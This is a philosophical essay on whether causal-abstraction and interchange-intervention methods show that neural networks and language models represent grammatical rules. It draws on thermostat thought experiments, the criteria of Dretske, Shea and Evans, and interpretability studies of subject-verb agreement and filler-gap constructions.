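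Causal matching has trouble accounting for misrepresentation. An experimenter can always set a state to the wrong value by hand, but errors in ordinary running are harder to describe. Suppose the engineer has wired one relay incorrectly, so that the heating stays off when the room is at 18 degrees and the setting is 21. We want to say that the wire misrepresents the room as warm enough. The rule "on if the room is colder than the setting" now fits 199 of the 200 cases, while the rule "on if the room is colder than the setting, except at 18 and 21" fits all 200. If the wire's content comes from the model that best matches the device's causal structure, it comes from the second rule. Under that rule the wire was supposed to be dead in this case, so it misrepresented nothing. The same reasoning removes every other mistake, since there is always a model that includes the mistakes, and it always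 matches better.

Geiger and colleagues discuss this problem for a network that a simple model almost, but not perfectly, abstracts. Strictly speaking, they say, the network implements the more complicated model that copies its errors. They suggest two reasons why the simple model might still be the better explanation. First, the larger system around the network may treat the network's departures from the simple model as errors and tend to correct them, so the simple model is an ideal that the network moves towards. Second, a general habit of preferring simple models may lead to better predictions.

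The appeal to correction suits a network in training, because a wrong answer leads to a change in the weights. It's less clear how it applies once the weights are fixed. We could say that the network keeps the contents it got in training, but this makes content depend on the past, as Dretske thinks it should. Simplicity helps less with the relay bank than it seems to, because although the simple rule predicts what most of the relays do, learning that one is faulty gives us no reason to expect a fault in any other. With a comparator, the simple rule and an account of the fault together predict how the other answers will change.

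People sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are on the table", and a grammar that allowed this sentence would fit their speech better than one that ruled it out. Linguists can still call the sentence a mistake because they follow Chomsky in distinguishing competence from performance. Their justification must be something other than a closer fit to the data, and the same must hold for a network. Geiger and colleagues accept that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some abstractions to others that may be more accurate. So no score on interchange interventions can settle by itself what a network's states represent.

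### Success on new cases

Shea's condition gives a reason for preferring one description to another. As Geiger and colleagues report it, he holds that we are justified in attributing representations to a network only when they play a central part in how it generalises. In a 2007 paper on connectionist systems, he argued that the things that have content are clusters of points in a hidden layer's activation space. Suppose we train a network to sort objects into kinds. We can explain its success on the training examples by saying that training adjusted the weights until it got them right, without mentioning what any hidden state stands for. Its success on new examples needs a better explanation. The usual one is that the network puts a new example in the same cluster as old ones that share a relevant property, and that later layers treat the whole cluster alike. This explains why the answers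 are right only if the cluster stands for the property.

This condition does separate the thermostats. If we let the temperature fall to 5 degrees, or use a sensor that measures half degrees, the comparator will still turn on the heating when the room is colder than the setting. The bank has no relay for 5 degrees or for 18.5, so there is nothing to explain in these new cases, and we have no reason to say that its wire stands for "colder than the setting" rather than for a long list of combinations.

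The "same relation" network also does well. Geiger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks with ordinary training generalised on such tasks, provided that each shape was a pattern over many units. Some researchers had argued that no neural network could do this properly. If each shape had its own unit, training would never usefully adjust the weights from the unit for a new shape. The network that aligns with the three-step model generalises like those in the earlier experiments. Geiger and colleagues also mention suggestive evidence from other networks that the ability to generalise appears at about the same time as algorithmic structure in the hidden layers, as general methods replace memorised answers.

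The value of testing on new cases depends on where they come from. Budding describes an image classifier, studied by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that correctly labelled pictures of horses by responding to a watermark found on every horse picture in its training set. It passed its first tests because the new pictures came from the same collection. On Shea's view, the state behind its answers should stand for the watermark, because that explains both its success on those pictures and its likely failure on a horse without one. A researcher who tried only pictures from the collection would have had no reason to prefer "watermark" to "horse" as what the state stands for.

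One could object that some systems never meet a new case. A speaker of Evans's language might learn all hundred sentences one at a time and still store them in the way T2 describes, with a state for each word. There would then be no success on new sentences for this structure to explain. A defender of Shea could answer that the speaker would succeed with a new word after hearing it once, and that this counterfactual success is enough.

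A relay bank that rounds is a more awkward case. If it rounds a reading of 18.4 to 18, it will give the right answer at most settings, even though it has no relay for 18.4. But at a setting of 21, it will round 20.6 to 21 and leave the heating off when it should be on. It succeeds because new readings are similar to stored cases, and much of what networks do may work the same way. So Shea's condition seems to be a matter of degree. The comparator succeeds wherever its sensor works, while the rounding bank succeeds only where the nearest relay gives the right answer. For a grammar, we would want to know whether a network succeeds on sentences unlike any in its training, or only on sentences similar to those it was trained on.

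### A role that depends on what a state indicates

Dretske wanted content to help explain behaviour. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he points out that a soprano's singing can shatter a glass, but the glass would shatter whatever her words meant. Similarly, an inner state could stand for something and cause behaviour without causing it because of what it stands for. Dretske therefore distinguished what triggers a piece of behaviour from what gave the trigger that effect. He thought a state causes behaviour because of its content only if it acquired its causal role because of what it indicates. Learning can bring this about. If a state regularly occurs in an animal when food is near, and reward strengthens the connection from that state to approaching, then the state now causes approaching because it indicated food.

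The training of a network can work in much the same way. Take a single hidden unit whose activation $h$ is 1 or 0, and which affects an output $y = wh$ through a weight $w$ that starts at 0. The target $t$ is 1 if two shapes match and −1 if they don't. After each example, a standard training rule changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t - y)\,h$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps, say 0.1. Suppose that $h$ is 1 exactly when the shapes match. The first matching pair raises the weight to 0.1, the second to 0.19, the third to 0.271, and it goes on rising towards 1. Pairs that don't match leave it alone, because $h$ is then 0. If instead $h$ is 1 in a random half of the examples, matching pairs push the weight up, the others push it down, and it stays near 0. So the unit that indicates a match comes to influence the answer, and the reason is that it indicates a match. In a deep network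 the hidden units change as well, so that they come to indicate more useful things, but the principle is similar.

The comparator thermostat also meets Dretske's condition, though only indirectly, because an engineer connected the comparator to the boiler on the grounds that its state indicates a room colder than the setting. But Dretske held that in such cases the purposes belong to the engineer, not the device. In the relay bank, the engineer chose each relay's wiring because of the single combination it responds to. Each relay therefore has its role because of what it indicates, not because of the rule. A network that has memorised its training examples could be in the same position. A network with random weights fails the condition, whatever alignment map a researcher finds, because nothing in its history connects what its states indicate with what they do.

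The watermark is a problem here too. In the classifier's training set, the watermark went with the horses, so a state that indicated one also indicated the other. The update rule would have changed the weights by the same amounts whichever of the two we name. Budding's example of a network that sorts cats from dogs raises the same problem, since the network might be using the shape of the ears or of the pupils. We can learn from the training history that a state got its role because of something it indicated, but if two properties always occurred together in training, we can't always tell which one it was.

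There is also an objection to bringing in history at all. Suppose a random number generator happens to produce the same weights as the trained "same relation" network. The two networks would give the same answers for the same immediate reasons, and pass the same interventions, but Dretske's condition would credit only the trained one with content. (A copy of the trained weights isn't such a case, because the copy has them as a result of the original's training.) Dretske's followers can accept this, because they hold that a state can't have a job unless something gave it that job. History seems less important for level 1.5, since how somebody had filled in the table of distances made no difference to what the table draws on. If that is right, learning is good evidence about the information a mechanism uses, and perhaps part of what gives its states their contents, but we shouldn't make it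 a separate requirement for drawing on a rule.

Geiger and colleagues similarly define implementation without reference to learning. But they think that predicting what a network will do in new circumstances, or after further training, requires understanding how it learns. If they are right, Dretske's question about the past is closely connected with Shea's question about new cases.

### Why tacit states aren't beliefs

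A state could satisfy all these conditions and still be very unlike a belief. Stich argued in 1978 that the states behind our grasp of grammar are isolated from the rest of our reasoning. Suppose your language system uses a certain rule, and a linguist persuades you that if this rule holds, Chomsky is badly mistaken. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If you believed the rule, you would have both premises and could easily draw the conclusion.

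Evans didn't count a speaker's state for "a" as a belief because beliefs serve many purposes, while this state contributes only to understanding and producing sentences that contain "a". In that respect it is more like a rat's avoidance of poison. If we called it a belief, we would predict a range of behaviour that doesn't occur.

Neither is a reason to deny that a mechanism draws on information. The comparator uses the relation between temperature and setting, even though it does so only to control a boiler. Peacocke's criterion applies to a particular mechanism, however narrow. A tacit state that isn't a belief calls for the other of the two kinds of explanation that *Tacit knowledge of grammar* distinguishes.

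However, isolation makes it harder to say exactly what the content is. The live wire in the thermostat could mean "the room is colder than the setting" or "turn on the boiler". Since the wire leads only to the boiler, nothing else the device does gives us reason to prefer one reading. If it also led to a display, a record of cold days and an alarm, we would have better reason to take it as a report about the room. Similarly, the content of a tacit rule of grammar used only for understanding speech is harder to determine than the content of a belief.

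A language model's states may not divide up the way a person's do. In the editing experiment, a change to the tower's location also affected a description of a walk, so the edited state served more than one purpose. For grammar, a researcher could alter the weights that make verbs agree with their subjects, and then ask the model to explain the agreement rule. If the explanation stayed the same while the sentences went wrong, the model would have separate states for producing sentences and for talking about grammar. A speaker who learned the rule at school might also have two such states.

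The table applies the conditions to the three devices. "Trained network" means the "same relation" network. The entries for misrepresentation assume we have some reason to prefer the simple rule to one that copies the errors.

| Condition | Comparator thermostat | Relay bank | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs stand for something | yes | yes | yes, by assumption |
| One component for each pattern | yes | no | a shared state, but the weights are untested |
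| Shared property engages the component | yes | no | probably, if similar patterns count |
| State carries information that the system uses | yes | yes | yes |
| State can misrepresent | yes | yes | yes |
| Content explains success on new cases | yes | no | yes, for new shapes |
| State has its role because of what it indicates | yes, through the engineer | only for single combinations | yes, through training |
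| State combines with other beliefs and serves many purposes | no | no | no |

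## What have experiments on language models shown about grammar?

Many experiments on grammar in language models test one rule of English, that a verb agrees in number with its subject. In "the key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb is singular because "key", the subject's head noun, is singular, even though the noun next to the verb is plural. Language models usually get this right. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes recurrent networks from 2016, which read a sentence one word at a time. They did well on agreement, though less well as more nouns came between the subject and the verb. It also describes a 2024 study by Lampinen, who noticed that earlier researchers had given instructions to their human subjects but not to the models. With a few examples in the prompt, a large language model did better than people on almost all the nested sentences tested. So the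 models' behaviour fits the head-noun rule quite well, but what produces that behaviour is still an open question.

### Sixteen swaps

There are two numbers for the head noun and two for the noun nearest the verb, which makes four phrases. Any of them can be the base and any of them the source, so there are 16 pairs. One high-level model has a variable for the head noun's number, and another has a variable for the nearest noun's number. After a swap, each model predicts the verb that suits its own noun in the source, whatever the base was:

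| Source phrase | Head-noun rule | Nearest-noun rule |
|---|---|---|
| the key to the cabinet | is | is |
| the key to the cabinets | is | are |
| the keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| the keys to the cabinets | are | are |

The rules differ on two of the four sources, and therefore on 8 of the 16 pairs. If a researcher used only the first and last phrases, both rules could get a perfect score.

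Even all 16 pairs prove little if she swaps a state near the end of the network. In the simplest design, the last layer gives every possible next word a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations $h$ at the last word of the phrase. If $w_{\text{is}}$ and $w_{\text{are}}$ are the weights for the two verbs, then

$$\text{score}(\text{are}) - \text{score}(\text{is}) = (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}) \cdot h$$

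Suppose she changes only the component of $h$ along the direction $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$, setting it to its value in the source. The difference between the scores then matches the source's, so the network prefers the source's verb. (This is only approximately true of most language models, because they rescale $h$ first.) If the network answers all four phrases correctly, all 16 swaps agree with the head-noun rule. They would also agree in a network that had memorised a separate answer for every phrase. The swaps are evidence against the nearest-noun rule, but the network's ordinary answers to the two middle phrases already were.

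To show that the network uses information about subjects, she would have to test earlier variables:

- the number of each noun
- which noun is the subject
- the subject's number, before the network turns it into a choice of verb

She would also need more varied phrases. In "the key to the cabinets" the subject comes first, so a network could do just as well by agreeing with the first noun. In "beside the cabinets the key", the subject comes second. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the numbers of the two nouns and let $S$ be 1 or 2, depending on which noun is the subject. The high-level model is then

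$$V = N_S, \qquad \text{output} = \text{"is" if } V \text{ is singular, "are" if } V \text{ is plural}$$

If the base is "the key to the cabinets" and the source is "beside the cabinets the key", the answer to both is "is". Changing only $S$ from 1 to 2 makes "cabinets" the subject of the base, so the model predicts "are". Swapping a late state could never produce this result, because it can only pass on the source's answer. The 8 phrases of this kind form 64 pairs, and in 8 of those pairs changing $S$ should give a verb that neither phrase gives by itself. Those 8 pairs are the best test of whether the network tracks which noun is the subject.

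### From the subject to the verb

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied subject-verb agreement in six language models, from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In each model he looked at the last word before the verb for a small set of directions that the model needs for agreement. He found a single direction in the late layers, and almost no effect in the early ones. When he reversed this direction in one of the models for "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. This is evidence that the direction controls the form of the verb, but it doesn't show how the model works out whether the subject is singular or plural.

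Schiffman measured agreement as how often a model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a plural phrase than after a singular one, so chance is 0.5. Across the models, the figure was at least 0.91 when he kept only this direction, at most 0.25 when he removed it, and at most 0.10 when he reversed it. He also tested the direction that the output layer uses, and only his own passed both the keeping and the removing tests. When he reversed his direction while the models wrote longer texts, GPT-2 Medium produced "all men is created equal", and the errors spread to verbs that he hadn't used to find the direction.

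So these models have a state for grammatical number that controls many verbs, which is more than a preference for one word over another. But a network that followed the nearest-noun rule would need such a state too. To learn whether the models draw on information about subjects, we would have to find out what sets that state.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, traced the state further back in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Information about the subject's number starts in the subject's embedding (and perhaps in other cues that carry the same information), spreads to other words in the middle layers, and reaches the position of the missing verb in the upper layers. Changing the activations along the direction that carried number had predictable effects on the verbs. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022),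 in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that they could read the number of both nouns and verbs from every layer of BERT, but along different directions. This suggests that a researcher can change a noun's number without directly changing the verb's, which helps with the problem of late states.

Neither result explains how a model picks the right noun. One possible mechanism is a set of attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Researchers had found four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to attend to the wrong noun. They used 48 sentences like "The flower by the bed is", each with two possible next words. In this example, "blooming" suits the flower and "made" suits the bed.

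Their measure places the full sentence between two reference sentences, "The flower is" and "The bed is". As a made-up example, suppose "blooming" gets 90 per cent of the probability that the two words share after "The flower is", 10 per cent after "The bed is", and 85 per cent after the full sentence. The preference for the subject is (0.85 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 0.94. The real average was also 0.94, and it fell only to 0.72 when the heads attended to the wrong noun. In the made-up example, a preference of 0.72 would mean that "blooming" still got about 68 per cent.

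Timkey and Linzen then did the same to randomly chosen sets of four other heads. In 12 per cent of 100,000 resamplings, the random heads had a larger effect, which is too often to conclude that the original four matter more. On a second measure, which uses the probabilities of all possible next words, the random heads had a larger effect in 3.5 per cent of resamplings, within the 5 per cent limit. They suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network. If so, the original four heads are a poor place to look for the rule, but the model may still draw on the information by another route, since a level 1.5 claim can be true whichever part of the network uses the information.

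### What a high score is worth

Many studies since 2024 report a log odds-ratio instead of interchange intervention accuracy. If the base calls for "is" and the source for "are", the score is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} \times \frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right)$$

where $p$ is a probability before the swap and $p'$ is one after it. A score of 0 means that the swap had no effect. Schiffman reversed a direction and didn't swap it, but his figures for the key and the cabinets show the scale: 0.51/0.06 × 0.75/0.01 is about 638, and the natural logarithm of 638 is about 6.5.

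Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used this score in *CausalGym* to compare seven ways of finding a direction in a network, including distributed alignment search. They built 29 tasks, most of them from an existing collection of grammatical tests, and ran them on the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. For every layer and every part of the sentence, they used 400 examples to find a direction and 100 others to test it. In the model with a billion weights, the average score was 10.74 for distributed alignment search, 3.66 for a linear probe (a classifier that learns to read a feature from the activations) and 0.03 for a random direction.

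Then they replaced the target words with arbitrary ones. For example, the search had to make the model output "dog" where "he" was correct, and "give" where "she" was. Distributed alignment search could still do this quite well, although no language model has learned such a connection. After they subtracted the effect on these control tasks, its score was 3.34 and the probe's was 4.24. The search even found an effect in an untrained model with random weights. Sutter and colleagues' proof had assumed maps of any complexity, but here a single linear direction was enough for some effect. So the score is evidence of something the model learned only to the extent that it exceeds what the same search finds in controls.

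CausalGym also has a narrower problem with agreement. The two sentences in each pair have the same noun nearest the verb, as in "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", so the tests cover only 4 of the 16 possible pairs. The subject is always the first noun, so the state the search finds could represent the number of the subject, the first noun or the verb.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used stricter controls than earlier work. It tested four models on number agreement, the gender of pronouns, and questions like "I know what she saw" in 15 languages, though no construction was tested in all 15. The researchers found a direction in a model's activations using one language, for example the one that distinguishes "the man near the cabinet" from "the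 men near the cabinet", and swapped the value along it in another. The effect was consistently larger than in two controls, one with unrelated target words and one with a different construction. It was also larger between languages with similar grammar.

The Italian for "is" and "are" is "è" and "sono", so a direction that works in both languages can't be just a preference for one English word. Some of the effective states were also in early layers at the first noun, long before the verb. This is good evidence for a fairly abstract state for number. But these sentences also put the subject first, and according to the paper, distributed alignment search does not reveal the complete mechanism. The paper's example is Arabic, which has a dual number for two things. If an English direction worked less well in Arabic, the method would show that something had gone wrong but couldn't identify the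 dual as the cause.

### One rule for seven constructions?

Agreement involves a single rule, but in other parts of grammar we can ask whether one rule or several produce similar behaviour. In "I know who the man liked", the verb has no object after it because "who" is its object. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. "It was the boy that the man liked" also has a gap, and most linguists think the two sentences share some structure. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models treat seven such constructions alike. The seven include questions, relative clauses and sentences like "The bagel, I liked".

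Researchers tested Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights on pairs of sentences in which only one had a filler. After "I know who the man liked", a full stop is likely. After "I know that the man liked", a word like "him" is likely. For each model, they learned one direction at each layer and position from the filler onwards. If the direction carries the information that a filler has not yet been matched with a gap, replacing the second sentence's value along it with the first sentence's value should make a full stop more likely. In one experiment, they learned the direction from all the constructions but one and tested it on the one left out.

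The experiments used two controls. The first was agreement in sentences like "The boys that the man liked are", where the distance between the related words is similar but the rule is different. The second used verbs that take an object, like "liked", and verbs that don't, like "ran", so that the likely next words were a full stop and "him", as in the filler-gap constructions. A direction that only meant "expect a full stop" would therefore have worked on the second control too. For sentences with one clause, the swaps worked significantly better on the filler-gap constructions than on either control at every position. The paper gives these results as odds scores, mostly relative to the score on the constructions that supplied the direction, so they can't be read as accuracies.

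Transfer was weaker when the direction came from sentences about people ("who") and the test sentences were about things ("what"), even within one construction. The rule doesn't distinguish people from things, so the state seems to carry something about the words as well. Directions tended to transfer better from common constructions to rare ones than from rare to common. A direction from sentences with one clause worked at the start of sentences with two, failed around the first verb, and recovered towards the second. The paper's explanation is that the model reads from left to right, so nothing indicates a second clause until the first verb, which is of a different type from the verbs in the one-clause sentences.

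Transfer to a construction left out of the search is the kind of success on new cases that Shea's condition requires. It supports the claim that one kind of state serves several constructions. It doesn't show that the model has one rule for producing that state, since seven separate procedures could all produce it. The paper reporting this transfer raises, but leaves open, the related question of how systematic behaviour has to be before it counts as following a rule. The high-level models in such studies are also very small. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) studies language models trained on little text. Its high-level model has a single yes-or-no variable for whether there is a filler, and the search for that variable covers 12 layers and 6 positions. Finding it in one of those 72 places would not show that the network has the structure of a whole grammar.

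Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for the parts that produce the state. They swapped the whole output of individual attention heads and other components, so they didn't have to learn a direction. In the Pythia model with a billion weights, the same three heads in the middle layers made the most difference across the filler-gap constructions, and they mattered much less when the model had to match capital cities with countries. Larger models also had a small shared set of heads. A shared set of heads is closer to Davies's causal common factor than a shared state is.

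Kumon and Yanaka found no such common factor for "any" and "ever". These words are acceptable after "No student has liked" but not after "The student has liked", and they are also acceptable in questions and conditionals and after "only". Early theories tried to cover such contexts with one principle, roughly that these words need a context in which a general claim implies a more specific one (if no student left, then no tall student left). That principle could correctly describe much of a model's behaviour even if the model relied on separate facts about each context, as T1 does in Evans's example. The model may in fact rely on separate facts, since the components that made the most difference varied across the eight contexts tested. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model might have a shared state that the method didn't find, and linguists no longer agree that there is a single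 principle.

Kumon and Yanaka tested the three heads by multiplying their outputs by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and giving the model pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. Larger factors mostly improved its choices for filler-gap sentences. They also helped with agreement, but only when a phrase or clause containing another noun came between the subject and the verb. They didn't noticeably help with "any" or several other parts of grammar. Kumon and Yanaka think the heads may help with relations between distant words in general. If so, the heads may carry information for many rules, and finding them wouldn't show that the model has a rule specifically about gaps.

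Kumon and Yanaka also tried distributed alignment search on entirely new vocabulary and new sentence patterns. Its scores dropped a lot, whereas the results of swapping whole components stayed much the same. They conclude that the learned direction had partly adapted to the words used to find it. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues later tried new target words, and the directions mostly still worked better than in the controls. That was an easier test, because the rest of each sentence was of the familiar kind. Swapping a whole component moves everything that differs between the two sentences, so we can't tell which difference the model responded to.

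### An experiment that could separate the two claims

To test whether a causal match is evidence about information, we need networks whose methods we already know. Imagine a miniature English with 20 nouns, each singular or plural, and two patterns, "the … to the …" and "beside the … the …". There are 40 noun forms for each gap, so there are 40 × 40 × 2 = 3,200 phrases, each followed by "is" or "are". We could train three kinds of network on them:

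- The word network receives the phrases word by word. We hold back a quarter of them and keep only networks that get those right.
- The code network receives one arbitrary code for each phrase, so nothing in its input shows that two phrases share a noun. It has to learn 3,200 separate answers.
- The first-noun network receives words too, but we train it only on the 1,600 phrases of the first pattern, and keep networks that still choose the first noun in the second pattern.

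All three give the right verb for the first 1,600 phrases, and swapping a late state will succeed in all of them. A good test of what information they draw on has to distinguish them.

Training networks from different random starting points would not be enough to make them use different methods. Schiffman trained three small transformers on sequences of four symbols. Their weights were quite different, and each relied on a different three-dimensional subspace of its activations, but those subspaces carried almost exactly the same information. The networks he trained on modular arithmetic also used similar methods, although the details varied. These were artificial tasks, and none of the studies of grammar described here compares networks trained to use different methods.

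The next step is to run the same search on each network, on an untrained copy of it, and with random directions and arbitrary target words. CausalGym includes all of these for at least some of its tasks. The newer studies mostly use unrelated tasks or target words. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026), a study of sentences that block questions, gave each search a control with the same sentences but reversed labels, and repeated it from five random starting points. None of these controls can distinguish the word network from the code network at a late layer, because both have a state that determines the verb.

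That requires the swap that changes which noun is the subject, tested on the 8 kinds of pair where the correct verb is one that neither phrase gives. The word network should pass if it has such a state. Timkey and Linzen's forced attention is close to this test, but it changes particular heads rather than a variable found by a search. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes another approach that treats a sentence as a set of roles, such as "subject of the first clause", and replaces the word in one role. This changes which word is the subject, but doesn't show how the network determines which word gets that role.

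A swap also doesn't change the weights, so the experiment has to include some new learning. Suppose we teach each network the singular noun "wug" with one phrase, "the wug to the cabinets is". Putting the 40 familiar noun forms in the other gap gives 79 more phrases with "wug" as the subject. A network that draws on the subject's number should get most of them right, though it might need a few more examples first. The code network should do no better than chance, because its codes for the new phrases have nothing in common with the code for the phrase it learned. This is Evans's test of learning. Kumon and Yanaka instead use new vocabulary to test whether a direction found by a researcher still works on words that the model already knows.

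*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models do worse on agreement when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, which may mean that they rely on narrower patterns rather than a general rule. But a model could also say "the key to the cabinets are" because it mistook "cabinets" for the subject and then applied the rule correctly. To find out, we could learn the state for $S$ from phrases the model gets right, read its value in the ones it gets wrong, and correct it. If the mistakes disappear, the state had misrepresented the subject, as Harding's third criterion requires. Correcting Schiffman's late state wouldn't settle this, because it should fix the verb whatever caused the mistake. None of the studies described here traces errors to an earlier state in this way.

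The last part is a second task that needs the same information. English verbs other than "be" don't show number in the past tense, but the subject's number still affects a later pronoun, as in "The keys to the cabinet vanished, so we replaced them". If we learn a direction for number from "is" and "are" and swap its value here, the model should predict "it" instead of "them". There is already some evidence of sharing. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found that the units for different kinds of agreement overlap, although Kumon and Yanaka point out that the study didn't test whether the units affect what the model does. The three heads that helped with both gaps and agreement did affect behaviour, but they are components, not states with known content. The pronoun test would go further than Budding's example of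 one fact behind many wordings, because one state for the subject's number would have to serve two different rules.
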